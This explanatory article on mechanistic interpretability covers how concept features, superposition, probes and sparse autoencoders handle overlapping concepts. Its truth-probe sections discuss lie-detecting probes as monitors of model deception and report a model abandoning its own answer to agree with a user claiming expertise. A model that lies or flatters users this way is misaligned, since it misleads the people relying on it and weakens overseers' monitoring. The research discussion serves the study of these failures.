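# Identifying discrete concept features in neural networks when categories overlap

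## What does it mean for a network to have a feature for a concept?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. Its behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Engineers choose this procedure without choosing what the network learns from it. Interpretability is the study of what networks have learned, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines the computation inside the network as well as its output. Much of this work is based on the expectation that each concept a network uses, such as "dog", "warm" or "written in French", is represented by some identifiable part of the network, which researchers call a feature.

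Features are hard to identify because concepts overlap. Every dog is an animal, a square may be blue, and no particular temperature separates cool water from warm. This matters to anyone who wants to detect a model's deception from its internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that jokes, fiction, role play and plain error also produce false statements without deceiving anyone. A monitor that tracked the wrong unit would flag a short story and might miss a real deception.

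### Activations, neurons and directions

Most of this research concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. At each layer, they compute a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point, and researchers mostly describe features in these geometric terms.

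A neuron is one entry in the list. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* explains that it corresponds geometrically to the vector with a 1 in one position and 0 in all the others, so any two neurons are at right angles. Whether neurons deserve special attention depends on the layer. In some layers the network applies a function to each entry separately, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This makes the axes of the space special, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls them a privileged basis. In other places, such as the residual stream (the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output), nothing makes the axes special. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing the model's output.

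Even where the axes are special, single neurons are often hard to interpret. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons seem to be common. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. That figure depends on how well GPT-4 explains neurons, and some recent work finds that neurons in certain layers are more interpretable than their reputation suggests.

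The usual remedy is to look at directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept by a fixed direction in activation space, and how far an activation extends along it measures how strongly the concept is present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the idea as a weighted sum of vectors. With a constant offset *b*, it reads

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

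where *h* is the activation, each *d* is a direction of length 1, and each *f* is the strength of one feature on the input at hand.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and no offset. Let "animal" have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "written in French" the direction (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles. A French sentence about animals, with "animal" at strength 2 and "French" at strength 1, gives the activation

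2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0).

Neither neuron represents a single concept, because each neuron's value mixes both. But multiplying the activation entry by entry with the "animal" direction and adding the results gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0, the strength of "animal". Doing the same with the "French" direction gives 1.0, the strength of "French".

If we add a third concept, "legal text", with the direction (1, 0), reading it from the same activation gives 2.0, although the sentence has nothing to do with law. In two dimensions, a third direction cannot be at right angles to both of the others, so both concepts interfere with the reading for "legal text".

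### Superposition

Large networks may nevertheless store features in superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as the idea that a layer of dimension *n* may linearly represent many more than *n* features. At most *n* directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A concept present at strength 2 then changes the reading for an unrelated concept by only about 0.03.

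Interference from active features adds up, though. If 40 features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with the reading of another feature is typically about √(40/4096), or 0.1. With 4,000 active, it is close to 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many features a network stores are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that, under this condition, a layer can hold exponentially many features and still allow linear access to them.

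Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such an arrangement. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into a layer with too few dimensions and then recover them. With five features, two dimensions and every feature usually active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features became rare, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. This required the final ReLU, which together with a negative offset could cut small amounts of interference to zero. A purely linear version of the network never stored extra features this way.

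It is less certain that large language models work the same way. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that they do, citing the millions of interpretable features that researchers have extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with far fewer dimensions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still regard superposition in large models as a hypothesis, because the extraction methods can yield interpretable features even without superposition. Their caution seems right, since researchers choose how many units to extract before they start, and the total therefore cannot by itself show how many features the network has.

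Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive kinds of context, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no superposition is involved.

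*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the directions of related features overlap in ways that reflect their meaning. Two directions may therefore be close because the concepts are related or because the network has too few dimensions to keep them further apart, and the angle between them is not enough to determine which.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

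*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of looking for features. Researchers can start from a concept and search for the part of the network that represents it, or divide the network into parts and then ask what each does.

Probes belong to the former approach. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples to read a concept from activations. To build one for "animal", a researcher collects texts that do and do not mention animals, records the activations, and fits a direction *w* and an offset *c* so that

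p = σ(w · h + c)

comes out near 1 for the animal texts and near 0 for the others. Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher has decided beforehand what the concept is and where its boundary runs, and high accuracy does not by itself establish that the network uses the direction found.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large dictionary, and each unit of the dictionary is a latent. The encoder computes how active every latent is:

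z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the latents' vectors, which are the columns of the matrix *D*:

ĥ = b + Dz

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c* to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Gradient-based training can't directly penalise the number of active latents, because that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. The columns of *D* normally have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every *z* and lengthening the columns to compensate. In the ReLU version, the penalty reduces weak latents to exactly zero, whereas a TopK autoencoder keeps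 the *k* largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers choose the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents.

The loss has no term for concepts. After training, a person or a second language model looks at the texts on which a latent fires and proposes a description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Two further claims each need their own evidence: that the latent corresponds to a feature of the network, and that this feature corresponds to the concept in the description.

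### Two senses of "feature"

Some of the trouble arises because "feature" has two meanings. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as being a curve or having a positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Most work on sparse autoencoders uses "feature" for a vehicle. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses it for content, so a feature's value depends only on the text, and features can exist without any language model.

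Even researchers who use "feature" to mean something in the network that represents a concept define it differently. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four uses in the literature: individual neurons, linear directions, elements of a learned dictionary, and components of circuits, which are subnetworks that carry out a particular computation. They define a feature as a subspace and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reserves the word for directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the concept and causally affects its expression. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any.

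These differences affect what counts as evidence. "The model has a dog feature" may mean that the model distinguishes texts about dogs from other texts, that one direction carries the distinction, or that some dictionary contains a latent that activates most strongly on texts about dogs. The model could distinguish these texts without a single unit for dogs. It is clearer to call the property a "concept" and the unit a "feature", and to call a trained autoencoder's unit a "latent" until there is reason to think it matches something in the network.

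A network may have more than one feature for the same concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a language model declines to answer a request. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model refuse more or less often, but other structures in the same model may also represent refusal.

### Three kinds of overlap

Nested concepts are the simplest case. Suppose the activation for a text about dogs contains a vector *a*, which it shares with texts about cats and horses, and a vector *s*, which is specific to dogs. We can describe this as two features, "animal" and "what is special about dogs", or as a single feature "dog" with the direction *a* + *s*. The activation is the same under both descriptions, and a probe for "animal" can succeed under either. Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few latents active, which favors the single "dog" feature. A broad "animal"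 latent may then fail to fire on texts that the narrower "dog" latent covers, which researchers call absorption.

"Blue" doesn't imply "square", or the reverse, and both may apply to the same thing. Correlations in the data often make such concepts hard to separate. If most of the blue things in the examples are square, a direction that tracks "square" will look like one that tracks "blue". Joshi and colleagues point out that when sentiment and topic always vary together in the data, a method cannot recover either separately. A dictionary may also have a latent for the combination "blue square", which leaves open whether the network has two features or three. And a plain sum of single-concept features doesn't show which color goes with which shape. "Blue" plus "square" plus "red" plus "circle" gives the same total for a blue square beside a red circle as for a red square beside a blue circle.

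Temperature varies continuously, so "cool", "warm" and "hot" are not separate categories. A method that assigns an on-off unit to each must impose boundaries between them, and different training runs may well place those boundaries differently. A single direction could instead represent temperature, with hot things further along it than cool ones, but the length of a vector may already represent something else. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), treats scaling a feature's vector as changing the feature's intensity but not its meaning. If length represents how strongly temperature figures in a text, it cannot also represent how hot the thing is, so the change from cool to hot has to appear as a change of angle. The activations would then trace a curve or surface, called a manifold, much as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) found the days of the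 week and the months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2.

### The tests a feature may face

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept: the part is active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. By this standard, Freiesleben finds very weak evidence that single units represent concepts. Work on sparse autoencoders has added more tests, so a claimed feature may now face five.

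1. A simple model can read the concept from the feature.
2. The feature fires on all cases of the concept and on no others.
3. Researchers find the same feature again with a new random seed, other data or another network.
4. The feature persists when the method divides concepts more finely or more coarsely, for instance with a larger dictionary.
5. Changing the feature changes the network's behaviour as the concept would lead one to expect.

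Bricken and colleagues ran most of these tests on one latent, for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and the share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% at its higher values. These figures measure specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity, the chance that the latent fires when the concept is present, was lower. For example, the latent did not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fired instead. In a second network, trained from another random seed, they found a latent whose activity correlated with the original's at 0.91. Switching off the original latent made the first network worse at predicting Arabic characters.

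This is good evidence for that latent, but the case is unusually easy. According to the paper, the concepts were chosen because they are simple to check, and Arabic script has its own range of character codes. "Warm" and "animal" have no equivalent, so someone first has to decide which cases count. Even for Arabic script, another latent represented part of the concept.

Researchers disagree about what a failure on the fourth test means. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one division to the other. Those who expect a network to have a single true set of features see this as a defect of the method. Williams and colleagues doubt that such a set exists, and would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control. On their view, "animal"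 and "terrier" may both be good units, for different purposes.

A feature can also pass one test and fail another. When Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main experiments on the open model Llama 3.1, they extracted latents and used them to steer the output. But the steering was fragile. Its effect varied with the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and thematically similar latents were hard to tell apart. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the claims that such tests can support, again using refusal as the example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If altering those activations makes the model refuse, they have an effect under the conditions tested, but they may not be *the* mechanism of refusal.

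## What does a successful probe show?

Suppose a probe uses a language model's activations to classify whether texts are about politicians, with 95% accuracy. This shows that the activations differ systematically between texts about politicians and the texts the researcher compared them with. How strongly this suggests that the model has a feature for politicians depends on how the researcher built the probe.

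### From labels to a direction

The researcher first labels texts as positive or negative examples of the concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows that the result depends heavily on the negative examples. If the dataset contains only people's names, a feature for politics in general will pick out the politicians just as well as a feature for politicians would. If the negative examples are random tokens, a feature for people will also pick them out, because few random tokens name a person. When concepts overlap, a probe tests a concept only against the alternatives included in the negative examples.

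For each text, the researcher can record the activation at the last token or an average over many tokens. Averaging loses detail, so a probe on the average activation of a French sentence can't distinguish a feature for French from one for French nouns.

Next comes the fitting of the direction *w* and the offset *c*, on one part of the examples. The simplest recipe subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

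w = μ₁ − μ₀

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies this difference by the inverse of the activations' covariance, which gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary for other reasons. Logistic regression adjusts *w* and *c* until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. These methods can give different directions on the same data, so speaking of *the* direction a probe finds is a little misleading.

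Finally, the researcher tests the probe on the examples held back from training. Two common measures are accuracy, which requires a cutoff (usually a predicted probability of 0.5), and AUROC, which doesn't. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

### A cutoff is not a category boundary

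For a graded property such as temperature, a classification probe needs a second cutoff, in the labels themselves. Someone has to decide that "hot" means above 30 degrees. A regression probe avoids this by predicting the number:

predicted temperature = w · h + c

Its usual score is R², the share of the variation in temperature that the predictions account for.

A small example shows what the classification probe can miss. Let the activation for a text about something at *t* degrees be

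h = t u + noise

where *u* is a vector of length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let the temperatures be spread evenly from 0 to 50. One researcher labels the texts "above 30 degrees" or not. The average activations of the two groups are 40*u* and 15*u*, and the difference is 25*u*. Another researcher uses "above 25 degrees". The averages are now 37.5*u* and 12.5*u*, and the difference is again 25*u*. Logistic regression also finds the direction *u* in both cases, since no other direction carries any information about temperature.

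The two probes differ only in their offset. If *u* is (0.6, 0.8), a text about something at 28 degrees produces the activation (16.8, 22.4) when there is no noise. Both probes compute 0.6 × 16.8 + 0.8 × 22.4 = 28, which is above one probe's cutoff of 25 and below the other's cutoff of 30, so the first outputs yes and the second outputs no. Noise that was stronger in some directions than in others would tilt the best direction away from *u*, but by the same amount for both cutoffs.

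Each probe is about 98.4% accurate, because it makes mistakes only within a degree or two of its cutoff. A probe for "above 17 degrees" would do equally well. High accuracy at 30 degrees therefore doesn't show that the network has a category beginning there, since the researcher chose that boundary. Using AUROC doesn't solve this, because it removes only the probe's cutoff, and the labels still depend on the researcher's. Trying several cutoffs is more informative. If the network had recorded only whether the temperature was above 30, the probe for 25 degrees would have misclassified everything between 25 and 30, a tenth of the examples.

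In this example a regression probe would have an R² of about 0.995. Real scores are lower and harder to read. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing R² with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict:

share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small networks trained to pool the results of several studies. On a new kind of data, the R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between them before and 82% after. Garg also rechecked four well-known studies, which had concluded that language models represent where places are, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and what demographic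 group a user belongs to. Some of these conclusions held up against a floor based only on the input text, but in other cases the text accounted for most of what the probe had found.

### How much of the work does the probe do?

A flexible enough probe can learn a task itself and use the activations only to tell one word from another. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

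A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, and the difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the random one, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Probing ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than probing its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer gave higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from making the word easier to recognise.

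Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, which makes that task a poor match for the real one. Researchers can address this objection by choosing a control that tests for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when patched into the model. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control,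 with an average AUROC margin of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model of similar size.

Gurnee and colleagues limited the probe differently, by letting it use at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, the probe looks for the single neuron that best matches a concept. They tested over 100 concepts in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, the probes needed combinations of polysemantic neurons, for instance to recognise the compound "social security". In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties such as "is Python code". Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, although some concepts split into finer ones as the models grew.

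The errors of a one-neuron probe can also hint at whether the neuron's feature is narrower or broader than the probed concept. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches. Suppose a neuron fires on all French nouns and nothing else, and that nouns are a fifth of all French tokens. As a detector of French, it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. A neuron that fires on all political text has low precision and high recall as a detector of politicians. But a neuron with low precision and high recall could also be polysemantic, firing on things unrelated to politics as well. Only inspecting its false positives can distinguish these two explanations. Gurnee and colleagues could not conclusively show that any neuron was monosemantic.

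### Present or used?

Controls can establish that the information is in the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the information and observing the effect on the output.

To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it and subtracted from every activation its component along the probe's direction. For a direction *w* of length 1, that is

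h′ = h − (w · h) w

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction as well, and continued until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The network was BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. It predicted 94% of the words correctly when they were visible in the input.

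| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removing the property. BERT clearly relied on parts of speech. A probe could also detect where phrases start, with accuracy far above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did no harm. The damage from removing grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

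The result also depended on the task. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, removing the information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. A property that the network does not use in one setting may therefore matter a little in another.

Overlap makes such experiments harder to interpret, because removing one property also removes others correlated with it. Erasing everything that predicts "dog" would probably erase much of "animal" too. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct value of the missing property and retraining the layers that followed. For parts of speech, word prediction recovered to 97.3%, which suggests that the removal did little other damage, although the extra training contributed to the recovery. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%.

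One can also add a direction instead of removing it, and see whether the output changes accordingly. Joshi and colleagues raise the possibility that, in the case of refusal, an earlier layer may represent some other concept that affects both the activations and whether the model refuses. Adding the direction guards against this. They also note cases in which an accurate probe's direction failed to steer the model reliably.

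### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

If the latents of a sparse autoencoder correspond to the concepts a network uses, they should be good inputs for probes. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should need less data and be more robust than one that can use any direction in activation space. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with the open model Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

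For each task, they picked the latents whose average activity differed most between the positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the activations themselves. In practice, people have to choose a method without seeing the test data, so they selected the one that did best on validation data for each task and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final score.

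With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them among the candidate probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder, either by cutting the training data to as few as two examples or by making one class as rare as 5%. The SAE probes brought no average improvement in either case. When they randomly flipped up to half of the training labels, validation data became unreliable for choosing a probe, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average.

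It also did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight latents that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the test data by 0.024. So the autoencoder had a suitable latent, but the selection procedure also chose latents that matched accidental patterns in the training set.

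These results count against the idea that each human concept has its own latent. Probes with more latents did better, as one would expect if a concept is spread over several. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports similar figures for an autoencoder trained on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Across the same 113 tasks, average accuracy was 76.3% with the best single latent and 80.0% with five. This benchmark was the most reliable of those Chanin audited, though it was still poor at distinguishing variants of the same kind of autoencoder.

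Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that probing is the wrong task for a sparse autoencoder. In probing, the concept is an input, because the researcher already knows it and has labels for it. They argue that autoencoders are valuable when the concept is an output, as when an auditor looks for an unsuspected property that is biasing a model, or a medical researcher looks for what in a set of records predicts an illness. A probe can't find such concepts, because training it requires labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of.

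The distinction is sound, and it limits what the 113 tasks can show, but it doesn't settle whether autoencoders are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoders to look for spurious correlations and faulty labels in datasets, which is closer to what Peng and colleagues have in mind, and got similar results with simpler methods. And after someone finds a possible new concept with an autoencoder, they still need labelled examples to check that the latent tracks it.

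### Truth as a contested boundary

Some statements are not clearly true or false, even though truth seems to have a sharper boundary than temperature. "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" is correct in a cartoon but neither true nor false of the real world, and a statement about a city that someone has just made up has no obvious truth value. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) found that probes trained only on true and false statements often classify such cases as true or false with high confidence.

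Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how much the answer depends on the labels. They used sixteen open models' activations on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. The statements that were neither true nor false were either about well-known fictional things or used invented names that could not have appeared in any model's training data, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

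They first trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved one kind of "neither" statement to the true side and retrained the probe on the same activations. They compared the two probes' directions and offsets and counted how many predictions flipped.

| Statements relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
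| Fictional things | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random numbers in place of activations | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

In the temperature example, changing the cutoff from 30 to 25 degrees moved the offset but left the direction unchanged. Relabelling invented statements would do the same if they lay between true and false ones on a single scale. Instead, relabelling rotated the direction, often by almost 90 degrees for word meanings, so "true" and "true or unheard of" are not two cutoffs on one scale.

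Dies and colleagues see the flips as a weakness in how the models represent truth. The experiment doesn't fully support that interpretation, because it changed only the labels. The sizes of the groups may also have contributed to the flips. The dataset on word meanings has about 3,500 invented statements and 2,500 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" class was invented. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because there were nearly as many fictional statements as true ones, and relabelling the fictional ones had a much smaller effect. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a revised version of the study, with 21 models, the share of true statements that the probe stopped classifying as true was almost always below 10%.

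### Does a truth probe carry over to new data?

If a probe has found a general feature for truth, it should work on kinds of falsehood that were not in its training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

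It failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the dataset counted *true* statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this last dataset scored 0.28 on ordinary truth, so it mostly ranked statements backwards. Arguably, it had learned a different concept, "does what the user expects", which coincides with truth in most other datasets.

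But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one of them. So the failure to transfer showed only that training on one kind of truth hadn't found the model's general direction for truth, not that the model lacked one. After removing the general directions, Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for one kind of truth but performed close to chance on the rest. They conclude that directions of many degrees of generality coexist, much as directions for "animal" and "dog" might.

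Other results confirm that good scores on familiar data are a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lie-detecting probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. In tests with access to the model's internal activations, performance on new types began to fall after about 560 training examples, while performance on the familiar type kept rising. One would expect this if the probe was getting better at recognising the particular dataset.

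A probe trained to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones may just be detecting the length of the answer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to classify whether that word was appropriate. Every type of answer appears equally often with the appropriate and the inappropriate word, so answer length no longer helps the probe.

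Both probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others. For Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe scored 0.77 on the original set and 0.65 and 0.54 on the new ones. The probe with the added word scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.65. Across all models, the probe with the added word did better in five of the six combinations of model and new dataset. But the two probes also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

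Bhandari and colleagues also report that probes with hidden layers mostly beat linear ones, and infer that a single direction misses part of the model's information about correctness. Their choice of labels is another possible explanation. Suppose the activation were just the sum of a vector for "correct answer" and a vector for the added word. Correctness would then lie along a single direction, but a linear probe for whether the two match would have an AUROC of 0.5, because matching depends on the combination. A probe with hidden layers could detect the match. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the task rather than from how the model represents correctness.

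Finding a truth direction also doesn't show that the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this by altering a model's activations while it labeled statements as true or false. They scaled the probe's direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe output as the average activation for true ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change in the model's answers and 1 means that it labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements.

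Ying and colleagues ran a related experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using factual questions that each had a right and a wrong answer. Steering along the directions for particular kinds of truth increased the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and using only factual questions favours directions learned from factual statements. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones, and that a probe can read this sum but only the narrower directions affect the model's output.

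## How does a sparse autoencoder divide concepts that overlap?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so its loss determines how it separates "animal" from "dog". When concepts overlap, the division with the lowest loss often differs from the one a person would choose.

### Why an "animal" latent may not fire on dogs

Let *a* and *d* be perpendicular vectors of length 1. A text about a dog has the activation *a* + *d*, a text about any other animal has *a*, and a text about no animal has 0. The obvious dictionary has an "animal" latent along *a* and a "dog" latent along *d*. An alternative dictionary has the same "animal" latent, but its "dog" latent is along *a* + *d*, scaled to length 1.

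Both dictionaries can rebuild every text perfectly. On a dog text, the obvious dictionary needs two active latents with a total activation of 2. The alternative needs only the "dog" latent, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. If 30% of animal texts are about dogs, the average total activation on animal texts is

obvious dictionary: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.30

alternative: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.41 = 1.12

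so the sparsity penalty favours the alternative.

The saving requires the "animal" latent to stay at zero on dog texts. The encoder can arrange this by reading the activation with *a* − *d* instead of *a*:

(a − d) · a = 1

(a − d) · (a + d) = 1 − 1 = 0

The latent's vector still points exactly along *a*, and the latent fires only on texts about animals, so its precision is 100%. But its recall has dropped to 70%. Someone who inspected only the texts it fires on would call it "animal" and have no reason to suspect that dogs were missing.

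Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that the sparsity penalty produces it. Halfway solutions don't stop the process. Suppose the "dog" latent takes over only a share δ of the animal direction, so that it points along *d* + δ*a*, and the "animal" latent supplies the rest. With vectors of length 1, the total activation on a dog text is

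(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0, through 1.62 at δ = 0.5, to 1.41 at δ = 1. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty to lower, but absorption frees one of its *k* places for another latent, which improves reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption there too.

Absorption also depends on where the activations lie. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a single latent can separate a set of activations from all others only if the convex hulls of the two groups (the smallest regions without dents that contain them) don't meet. In the example, a latent for "animals except dogs" is possible because *a* doesn't lie on the line from 0 to *a* + *d*. Real activations are more scattered, so a boundary that separates the two groups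 may not exist.

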